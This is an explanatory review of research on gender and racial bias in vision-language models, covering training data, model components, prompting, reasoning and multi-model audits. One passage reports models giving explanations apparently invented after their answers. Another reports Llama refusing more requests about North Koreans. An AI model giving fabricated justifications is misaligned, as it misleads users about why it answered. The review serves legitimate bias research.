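Girrbach and colleagues next searched the alt text for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest", and compared the people in those pictures with the dataset as a whole. The share of men was 57% higher than expected. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, about three times the expected figure, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were 13% to 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

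These are relative changes, and White people are so common in LAION-400M that they are probably still the largest group in the crime-related pictures. The relative change matters more for a contrastive model, though, because the loss rewards learning which words appear unusually often with which pictures. The word search also cannot distinguish a suspect from a victim, a police officer or an actor. A contrastive model has the same difficulty because it receives only the picture and its caption.

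The tone of the captions differs as well. Of the captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern. But a hate-speech detector gave high scores more often to captions of pictures of women, many of them pornographic. The detector's training concentrated on hatred of women and immigrants, which may account for some of the difference.

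### How well the counts predict the models

Several open CLIP models learned from LAION-400M, so Girrbach and colleagues could compare the skew in the data with the skew in the models. They used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which occurs at least 100 times in the alt text. To measure the skew in the data, they took the pictures that have the word in the caption and show people of only one gender, and calculated what share of them show women. For the skew in the model, they used

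$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

where $F$ and $M$ are sets of pictures of women and men and $c$ is the word. A positive value means that the word is closer to the pictures of women.

A linear fit predicting the second measure from the first had an $R^2$ of 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and of 0.57 and 0.64 with two other picture sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The researchers also asked two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on related LAION data, for "a picture of a" sailor, client and so on, and counted how often the generated person was a woman. The results were similar, with $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.63.

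This is the basis for the claim that direct co-occurrences predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. The figure refers to variation between words, so it measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men, but not how strongly they lean. The fit would be just as good if a model doubled every skew in its data or shifted every word equally towards men. The relationship is also a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on altered captions to see whether its bias changed.

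Using a curve instead of a straight line explains only another one to three percentage points. The remaining errors have a pattern. Words that occur about equally often with women and men tend to lean male in CLIP, although the ideal formula predicts a slight lean towards women, the rarer group. Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for many words whose training pictures show mostly women. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links explain part of this. If "tutu" often occurs with "ballet", and "ballet" with women, "tutu" could acquire a female association even from captions of pictures without people. The optimizer and the sampling method may matter too, but testing that would require training new models.

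The fit is also much weaker within narrower sets of words. All of the 59 crime words tested except "felony" lean male in both the data and CLIP, but how far a crime word leans in the data poorly predicts how far it leans in CLIP. The 60–70% figure applies only to gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who are not White.

Since models produced the labels, some of the measured skew could come from the labelling. If a classifier tends to label a half-hidden mechanic "male" because of the overalls, it adds to the count of male mechanics. InternVL3-2B helped to create the dataset's gender labels and also labelled the people drawn by Stable Diffusion, so such a tendency would affect both sides of the comparison and make the fit look better than it is. The effect is probably small for gender, given the human checks and the fit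 on pictures with human labels. The race figures deserve more caution because the race classifier learned from pictures whose captions named a country or group. A headscarf or a desert might therefore make the label "Middle Eastern" more likely, and part of the 206% could reflect such cues. Requiring three models to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors common to all three.

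### What filtering removes

LAION-400M's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each picture with its alt text and kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. The biases of one model can therefore influence which data later models learn from.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied a filter of this type to 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. The filter came from DataComp, a project for comparing ways of selecting training data. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities were less likely to pass than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language.

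In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more of them male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that is already scarce loses a larger share of its pictures. Female faces passed the filter more often than male ones among the young, but less often among older people. Race did not follow the same rule, as pictures that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed most often, followed by those it grouped with White faces and then Asian faces.

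The filter also changed how often certain words appeared alongside mentions of men or women. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear on websites with better alt text, but the model trained afterward still learns from the filtered data.

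Bias can build up if a model repeatedly filters its own training data. According to *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), the model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper's method mixes in other data to counteract this.

Whether filtering the training data makes a model more biased depends on how bias is measured. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how closely 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets, associate different groups with pleasant and unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, but the model's architecture, its size and the amount of data did not. Models trained on DFN, a family of datasets filtered by a neural network, had the strongest associations.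 They scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on CC12M, a smaller web dataset, while LAION models scored 0.33 higher than the CC12M models.

The same calculation includes harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and these are stronger in more capable models. Part of DFN's high score may therefore reflect better learning in general. Who appears in the pictures is unlikely to explain the difference from CC12M, because Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in CC12M and found a mix of genders and races similar to LAION-400M's. CC12M's makers replaced names in the captions with "person", which Ghate and colleagues suggest may have weakened the associations, though they did not test this.

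Models trained on filtered data do well on a different measure. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models, partly on whether they can recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The score is the accuracy for the group with the worst results, typically blond men, who are rare in that collection. Models trained on one of the DFN datasets had the highest average, 86.2%. The study's largest advantage for curated data, about 25 percentage points, comes from pictures of cars. The two findings are compatible because a filter that keeps accurate captions can help a model recognize a blond man as blond and still leave it with a stronger link between some groups and unpleasant words.

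### The same design with different data

Al Sahili and colleagues compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million unpublished image-text pairs, and the OpenCLIP models on either 400 million or two billion pairs from LAION. Each came with a small or a large encoder. The researchers tested the models on FairFace, a set of cropped faces balanced by race and gender, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices. The table gives the Max Skew, the largest relative difference between groups, for crime-related labels. The race figures are averages over all pairs of racial groups.

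| Model | Encoder | Training pairs | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP | large | 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP | small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP | large | 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP | small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
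| OpenCLIP | large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

These figures come from the paper's main results. They do not match a second table in the paper, which lists differences between models and repeats some of CLIP's values in rows meant for OpenCLIP.

According to the abstract, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. The results for crime labels are mostly the opposite. With the large encoder, the gender skew rises from 0.23 to 2.18 on FairFace and from 0.20 to 3.10 on PATA. With the small encoder, it falls on FairFace but rises on PATA. The racial skew increases in only one of the four comparisons, the large encoder on PATA.

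Even the increase from 0.23 to 2.18 is less dramatic than it looks. The large CLIP model gave a crime-related label to 13% of the FairFace portraits, and its OpenCLIP counterpart, trained on LAION, gave one to 3%. Since half of the portraits show women, the gap between the genders is about 3 percentage points in both models. The OpenCLIP model gave these labels to far fewer people, but distributed them much less evenly between men and women.

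Enlarging the encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP on both picture sets, but increased it on both sets in the OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Expanding the LAION training data from 400 million to two billion pairs increased the skew in six of eight comparisons, so the paper's statement that every measure got worse is too strong.

The comparison shows that models with the same design and a similar amount of data can have very different biases, and that a larger encoder can reduce bias with one dataset and increase it with another. It does not establish that either dataset is fairer overall. Because it includes only one trained model for each combination of encoder size and dataset, some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs.

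### More data and human first impressions

An earlier study, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason why more data might increase bias. The researchers used 1,004 artificial faces that people had rated on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness. For each face, they compared CLIP's similarity scores for two opposite captions, such as "outgoing" and "shy", and then correlated the results with the human ratings.

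Models trained on 80 million LAION pairs already followed human ratings of happiness fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.76. For trustworthiness, which nobody can see in a face, the correlation was −0.06 with 80 million pairs, 0.04 with 400 million and 0.36 with two billion. The larger datasets apparently contained enough examples for the models to pick up a common prejudice about what a trustworthy person looks like. For "liberal", however, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.14.

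Later work has not established this as a general rule. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size, but they compared datasets from different sources, whereas Wolfe and colleagues compared larger and smaller samples of LAION. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on more data tend to perform better on the group they handle worst. Girrbach and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues in which larger LAION datasets made CLIP-style models less likely to label people as animals. In some large models, however, the larger datasets raised the probability of labelling Black men "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69%, while in some smaller models they lowered it.

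Wolfe and colleagues found that the more people agreed with each other about an attribute, the more closely CLIP followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 in three families of models. Dataset size was a much weaker predictor. OpenAI's models and the LAION models learned from separately collected data, yet they followed human opinion on largely the same attributes (a correlation of 0.82). Part of that similarity comes from visible attributes such as age, which any good model should recognize. But an impression that most people share is likely to appear in any large sample of the web, so two models can both learn it from separately collected data.

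## Which parts of the model, and which later training, change the bias?

Skewed training data can link "nurse" with women, and several parts of a finished chatbot could contain that link. Later training or the wording of a prompt can strengthen, weaken or hide it. To find out what one part contributes, researchers change only that part and see how the answers differ.

### The vision encoder

CLIP's vision encoder is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Each head gathers information from across the picture and adds a list of numbers to a running total, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place.

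Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for sources of gender bias among the 384 attention heads of a CLIP model, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The unmodified model labelled 78% of the female doctors "nurse", compared with 39% of the male doctors. The researchers looked for heads whose output lined up with one particular gender description, such as "woman". They then replaced each of these heads' output with its average over all the photographs, which stops the head from distinguishing one picture from another. Doing this to four heads in the last three layers weakened the link between gender and predicted occupation, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. Doing the same to random heads from those layers did not have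 this effect.

The measured bias fell by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362. The comparison with random heads also favored the search, which tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that lowered the bias most without hurting accuracy, on the same photographs that supplied the final result. Cancelling the suspect heads had weaker and less consistent effects on age bias, which suggests that more of the network carries that bias.

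This shows that the encoder holds some of the bias, but not whether it holds more than the text side does. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared the two in GLIP, a model that searches a picture for objects named in a list. For each object, they measured how often GLIP wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women, took the difference, and then added up the differences for all objects. Masking the person in the picture cut the total by 33% on one dataset and 13% on another. Replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text cut it by 15% and 6%. However, GLIP's text was little more than a list of object names, so it contained few words that a text-side bias could affect. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the result.

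In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained either the text side or the vision side of a model on examples that contradict stereotypes, keeping the other side frozen. They then tested how accurately the model chose "his" or "her" for people at work. In pictures of two people, CLIP's accuracy differed by 30 percentage points between men and women. Retraining the text encoder reduced the gap to 17 points, and retraining the vision encoder reduced it to 8. In PaliGemma 2, a generative model, retraining the text side helped more.

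The experiment by Kavuri and colleagues identifies which part of CLIP is easier to correct, which may not be the part that caused the bias. They conclude that the more biased part is the one whose retraining helps most. But CLIP's score depends on how well the numbers representing a picture match those representing a caption, so changing the picture's numbers can compensate for a fault in the caption's.

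### The language model

The simplest way to test the language model alone is to remove the image. Raj and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 to choose people for roles with and without images. The model chose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often with text alone. Raj and colleagues attribute the change to the vision encoder, but an image also gives the language model new material to interpret, so either part could be responsible.

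*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tests how models write about people in social relationships when given the full image, a blank image or text alone. Gender bias appeared in all three conditions. Removing the image usually changed the size of the bias but not its direction, so the language model can produce gendered stories from the prompt alone. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes bias to language. It reports that mentioning a disability in the prompt leads models to speculate beyond what the picture shows. An effect on the language side is unsurprising, since the prompt introduces the disability, and the paper leaves to future work which parts of the image the models attend to.

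A more detailed method is activation replacement, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that produce it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this analysis to gender bias in text-only models and found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

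In September 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, used the method on eight generative models, including several versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Suppose that a photograph shows a female nurse:

1. The researchers ask, "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and save the values $A_0$ at one layer.
2. They ask the same question with "male" and record the values $A_1$ at that layer.
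3. They repeat the second run but replace that layer's values with the mixture $\alpha A_0 + (1-\alpha)A_1$, normally with $\alpha = 0.4$, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

The more the answer changes, the more sensitive it is to that layer. Zhao and colleagues divide this change by the total effect of switching the gender word. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, on photographs of people at work, this ratio rose from 33% at the first language layer to 65% at the last, but stayed at 33–35% across the vision layers. In InstructBLIP, the ratio was almost zero for the vision layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that answers are most sensitive to the language layers, and that the pattern depends on the model's design.

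The design of the test makes that conclusion almost unavoidable. A language layer contains everything that later layers will use from both the picture and the question, so replacing all of its values would restore the first answer in any model, biased or not. LLaVA's vision encoder processes only the picture, so its values should be identical in the two runs and swapping them should have no effect. The reported 33–35% for the encoder's layers is therefore hard to interpret and may be an artefact. Testing how a model responds to a pictured person's gender would require two runs with the same question and matched images of a man and a woman.

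Changing a high-scoring layer may not reduce the bias. Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's score and the resulting change in bias, which could easily be chance with so few layers. Weakening the layer with the second-highest score had almost no effect. Weakening the vision layers had a large effect, but the researchers warn that this may have made the model worse at processing images rather than fairer.

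### Pictures that hide the person's gender

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, May 2026) traces gender associations through the network. The researchers used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations, and a human checker discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. When asked what the person was doing, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes did, usually calling the person male.

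The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female". The table shows how often the models guessed "male" for six of the occupations, next to the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

| Occupation | Women in the job (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
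| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The pictures do not show gender, so every guess is an unwarranted inference. The guesses do not simply follow occupational stereotypes, because a model that did so would call the hairdressers women.

To see what happens inside the models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues followed the picture's visual tokens through the language model. At each layer, they converted a token into a form that they could compare with 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male words, such as "father". They found the 20 words closest to the token and calculated

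$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. A token with 14 female and six male neighbours would score 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction. When the researchers randomly reassigned the words' genders, the signal shrank by 98%, so it does depend on what the words mean.

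For firefighters and construction workers, the score was male throughout. For nurses and makeup artists, it was female from the early layers on and peaked about three-quarters of the way through. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it became moderately female in the middle layers, but the female signal collapsed near the end, and in some cases the score became male. No occupation had a male score in the middle and a mostly female guess. The general pattern appeared in all four models, though in LLaVA the female signal only faded towards zero.

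Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. They attribute this to the models treating workers as male by default, so that only female associations conflict with the default. They do not know where this default comes from or which components suppress the female associations.

Two interventions show that the gender signal in the middle layers affects the model's answer. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, the researchers removed the part of each visual token that lay along a female-to-male direction. The share of female answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. With 20 pictures per occupation, those are net drops of seven and four pictures. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while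 adding a random direction of equal size had almost no effect.

The evidence that the late loss causes the male guesses is weaker. The scores come from the positions of the picture's patches, but the model produces its answer at the end of the question, after earlier layers have carried information there. The last layer's values at the picture's positions don't affect the answer, so the late loss could be a side effect of whatever produces the male guesses.

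Other models also fail to use information they have encoded. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimate that in 84% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's, the model's internal values contained the evidence for the right answer. This resembles the late loss of the female signal, except that their questions have visible right answers, such as the colour of a traffic light. A faceless florist has no visible gender, so the lost signal is itself a stereotype, and preserving it would only replace one unwarranted guess with another.

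The researchers also changed the colour of one piece of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. They then gave Qwen2-VL occupation names without pictures. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female signal grew towards the last layers instead of collapsing as it had with pictures. They infer from this contrast that the associations originate in the vision encoder, not the language model.

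This inference goes too far, because a picture of a florist and the word "florist" both pass through the language model, where the collapse happens. The contrast shows only that the model processes the two differently. The early layers are more informative. Some pictures already have a clear male or female score when they enter the language model, so the encoder, or the network that connects it to the language model, probably supplies part of the association. For florists and hairdressers, however, much of the female signal builds up inside the language model.

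### Post-training

Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL before and after instruction tuning, which is the most direct way to isolate the effect of post-training. The late loss of the female signal was already present in the base model and was stronger in the instruction-tuned model. They conclude that pretraining creates the asymmetry and instruction tuning amplifies it.

This is good evidence that post-training did not create the pattern in Qwen2-VL, but it covers only one model and compares internal scores rather than answers. Because "pretraining" here also includes the stage in which the encoder and language model were trained together, the result shows when the pattern arose but not which part of the model learned it.

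Post-training probably explains why most of the models avoided mentioning gender in their descriptions. As with refusals, the underlying association can remain despite careful wording, since the same models guessed male when they had to choose. The training may also protect against some biases and not others. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, found that four commercial models readily judged strangers' competence from their faces. The researchers suspect that developers have concentrated on race and gender and overlooked facial structure.

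### Examples in the prompt

Putting solved examples before the question, a technique called in-context learning, can change a model's behaviour without any training. Because the model stays the same, any change in the group gap must come from the prompt.

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six open models up to eight examples, each a picture with a correct response. The examples showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. The bias score was the error rate on pictures of men minus the error rate on pictures of women.

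The largest effects came when the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work. Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 made errors on women 27.5 percentage points more often than on men. After eight examples showing women, it made errors on men 27.2 points more often. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL got the gender of 85.5% of the women wrong after male-only examples and 9.7% after female-only ones. These figures may partly reflect copying, because a model that sees eight examples with the correct answer "his" can continue the pattern without associating the job any more strongly with men.

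Captions are a better test of this, because the model has to write a whole description. The effect was usually in the same direction but far smaller. Phi-3.5-Vision got the gender of 2.25% of the women wrong after eight male-only examples and 0.79% after eight female-only ones. Xiang and colleagues also tested three of the models on visual question answering, where the examples' gender made almost no difference. Those answers did not need to mention gender, so the examples seem to influence which gender words a model uses more than how well it understands pictures of men and women.

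Using examples with equal numbers of men and women did not always restore the original behaviour. Phi-3.5-Vision's bias score for captions was −0.09 without examples, −0.75 with eight balanced ones and −1.88 with eight that showed only men. Choosing examples by their similarity to the test picture gave about −2.3, because the pool contained twice as many men as women. Xiang and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with AI-generated pictures, which reduced the bias in three of four models, usually by less than half a percentage point.

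### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning could reduce bias if it exposed a lack of evidence for a model's guess, but it could also just add a plausible-sounding explanation to the same guess. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, showed five open models 420 cropped faces from FairFace, 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. The models were Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two of LLaVA-1.5. For each face, the models had to choose from 32 occupations, including "criminal". The three prompts called for one label alone, one label with reasons, and the three best labels with reasons.

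Whether or not they were asked for reasons, the models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men. Asking for reasons lowered the peaks for "homemaker", "criminal" and "business owner" but raised the one for "social worker". Some of the numbers are tiny. The count for "criminal" fell from eight to five, although the five models together made 2,100 choices with each single-label prompt.

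The models' explanations were inconsistent. In the smaller Qwen model's explanations, a smile was a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker, and a turban was a reason to choose "criminal". In the larger LLaVA model's explanations, a turban was a reason to choose "homemaker". Desai and colleagues suspect that the reasons were made up after the choices.

The prompt made this result almost certain. It required the label before the reasoning, so the written reasons came too late to influence the label. The study provides useful evidence that a model's explanation can be unreliable, but little evidence about whether thinking before answering reduces bias.

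In one of their tests, Marin-Llobet and colleagues put the reasoning before the answer. Shown an obscured florist, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not specific to a gender, and guessed male. This single example doesn't show how often the model responds this way. Lehr and colleagues found that three newer reasoning models favoured competent-looking faces at least as often as the older GPT-4o, but those models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

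### Encoder or language?

The evidence that the bias lies in the encoder comes from tests in which CLIP chose occupations and pronouns, GLIP detected objects, and four generative models guessed the gender of obscured workers. The evidence that it lies on the language side comes from PaliGemma 2 choosing pronouns, and from generative models whose prompts named a gender, a disability or a relationship. Most of these studies found the bias on the side where the researchers had looked for it or had introduced the difference being tested. Kavuri and colleagues, by contrast, treated both sides alike and got opposite answers for two models.

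Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions: which part of the model holds an association, and what material taught it. Lehr and colleagues think models most likely learned to judge faces from natural language, but they did not test this. Banaji is an author of both that paper and the ambiguous-image study, but the two papers concern different judgments, so they could both be right. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* reports a third possibility. The researcher, Kramer, found that ChatGPT judged attractive faces to be more confident and intelligent, and supposed that it had learned this from the text accompanying images online. If so, the bias came from language but could still be in the vision encoder, because encoders like CLIP's learn from this kind of text. For example, the CLIP models that partly follow human ratings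 of trustworthiness learned to do so without a chatbot's language model.

Deciding between these accounts would require training new models. A researcher could train one encoder on ordinary captions and another on the same pictures, with words about people's character, gender and occupation removed from the captions. The researcher could also train one language model on ordinary text and another on text without passages that connect those traits with appearance. Combining each encoder with each language model gives four systems. All four would need the same connecting network and the same further training. The data for that further training would also have to exclude these associations, or it could teach the bias again. Brown and colleagues have built comparable models with different vision components for another purpose, so the approach is feasible, though expensive.

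The researcher would then give all four systems matched images of men and women, obscured workers, and faces altered to look more or less competent. If Lehr and colleagues are right, the judgments of competence should depend mainly on the language model. If Marin-Llobet and colleagues are right, the gender associations should depend mainly on the encoder. The researcher would need to train each combination several times to separate these effects from chance. If a bias appeared only when both parts had learned from ordinary data, neither account would be sufficient.

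## What does comparing several models reveal that testing one does not?

Comparing several models can show whether a gap between groups of people in a model's answers is inherent in the task or depends on the model, which testing one model leaves open. If one model calls women in scrubs "nurse" far more often than men in scrubs, and another gives balanced answers about the same pictures, the first model's gap was avoidable. This comparison requires only the models' answers, while tracing a bias to one part of a model requires access to its internal values or its training, which companies rarely give for commercial products.

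### Two uses of a comparison

Testers compare models for two purposes. An audit compares the models' gaps between groups of people on the same set of pictures, to assess the models themselves. A per-image check sends pictures on which the models disagree to a human reviewer, to catch doubtful answers. Models can have equal gaps and still disagree on many pictures. Suppose two models each label 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men "nurse", but often choose different people. Both have a gap of 20 percentage points, so the audit finds no difference between them, while the check could flag dozens of pictures.

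An audit has five steps:

1. Gather pictures of people from each group, matched as closely as possible, and give every model the same set.
2. Use the same wordings for every model, and run each request several times, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next.
3. Map the answers to common categories, so that "physician" and "doctor" count as the same answer.
4. Record refusals as a separate outcome and count them for each group.
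5. Calculate each model's group gap and then the difference between the gaps, with a margin of error for that difference.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three models written requests, without images, about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this gap from the results. Scoring refusals as ordinary text does not help either. One word-list method rated them as free of bias, so including them lowered the ratio between the two nationalities' bias scores from 2.16 to 1.95 and made the group Llama refused to discuss more often appear better treated.

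Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the completed answers. Finding the refusals also takes care. Their first filter searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one. In their second set of requests, this mistake would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Refusals also affect which pictures an audit of vision-language models compares. Hirota and colleagues found high refusal rates on earlier benchmarks. If two models refuse different requests, their remaining answers may be about largely different people.

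The fifth step guards against the common mistake of concluding that one model is more biased than another because only its gap is statistically significant. Suppose that model A has a gap of 12 percentage points and model B a gap of 4, each measured on 200 women and 200 men with answer rates near 50%. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so A's gap is statistically significant and B's is not. But the gaps differ by only 8 points, with a margin of about 14 if the models' answers are unrelated (less if they tend to give the same answers), so the audit has not shown that A is more biased than B. Repeated runs do not fix this, because ten answers about one photograph provide little more information about women in general than one answer does. Kashif and colleagues accounted for repeated answers by keeping all the answers to a prompt together when they estimated their margins of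 error.

### Flagging single answers

In *HalluWord* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in models' answers about images, two models mark the false words in each answer. Their markings differed in 16.66% of the answers, and a person reviewed the disputed parts. People also audited 300 answers on which the markings overlapped. Without such an audit, nobody would notice the errors that both models miss.

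Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, built a more elaborate check for bias. They gave six models 1,900 combinations of an image and a prompt, covering five racial and ethnic groups as well as brands, technologies and political topics. Each model answered ten times. A language model then sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers calculated a suspicion score for each model on each combination:

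$$S = C \times D$$

The confidence $C$ is 1 when all ten of a model's answers mean the same thing, and lower when their meanings vary. The divergence $D$ measures how far the model's mix of answers is from the average mix of the other models, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). VISTA flags a score of at least 0.6.

If one model always answers "nurse" and the others always answer "doctor", the first model's score, $D$, is 1. If half of the other models' answers are also "nurse", $D$ falls to 0.56 and VISTA does not flag the model. If every model always answers "nurse", every score is 0. Liao and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to find anomalies in one model, not biases that all the models share.

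VISTA flagged 142 of 11,400 cases, or 1.2%. Four people reviewed the flags and confirmed 137, but nobody knows how many anomalies the method missed. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84 of the flags, some because it linked Black people's skin tone and facial symmetry to their personal qualities.

In a separate test, Liao and colleagues trained models to give negative answers about particular brands, and VISTA detected 14 of the 15 altered models, with one false alarm among 15 unaltered ones. Those biases were strong, with 48% to 91% of answers negative. VISTA would probably miss a model that labels 60% of women and 45% of men "nurse", because its answers vary too much for high confidence, but an audit with enough pictures would find that gap.

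### Three face classifiers

The best-known audit of commercial systems is older than today's vision-language models. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three services that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The pictures were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type labels, and the gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. The table gives the percentage of each group that the services got wrong. (The paper calls this one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures only fit together if they are shares of each group.)

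| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A test of any one service would have found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. Comparing the three shows that they shared this problem to different degrees, since Microsoft's error rate for these women was about 14 percentage points below the other two. It also reveals a difference between IBM and Face++, which had similar error rates for these women. IBM made many errors on darker-skinned men too, while Face++ made almost none, so dark skin alone cannot explain Face++'s errors on women.

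Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone to check whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have explained the results. The South African images had a resolution comparable to that of the European portraits, and the members had a wide range of skin types. Among these members, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

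Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rates between the worst and best group had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making their service worse for everyone else. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison that the gap was avoidable, because the same companies did better on the same portraits.

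It is less certain that the bad publicity caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018 and none of the lighter-skinned men. But there are no earlier figures for these two companies, so nobody can tell whether they were also improving at the same time.

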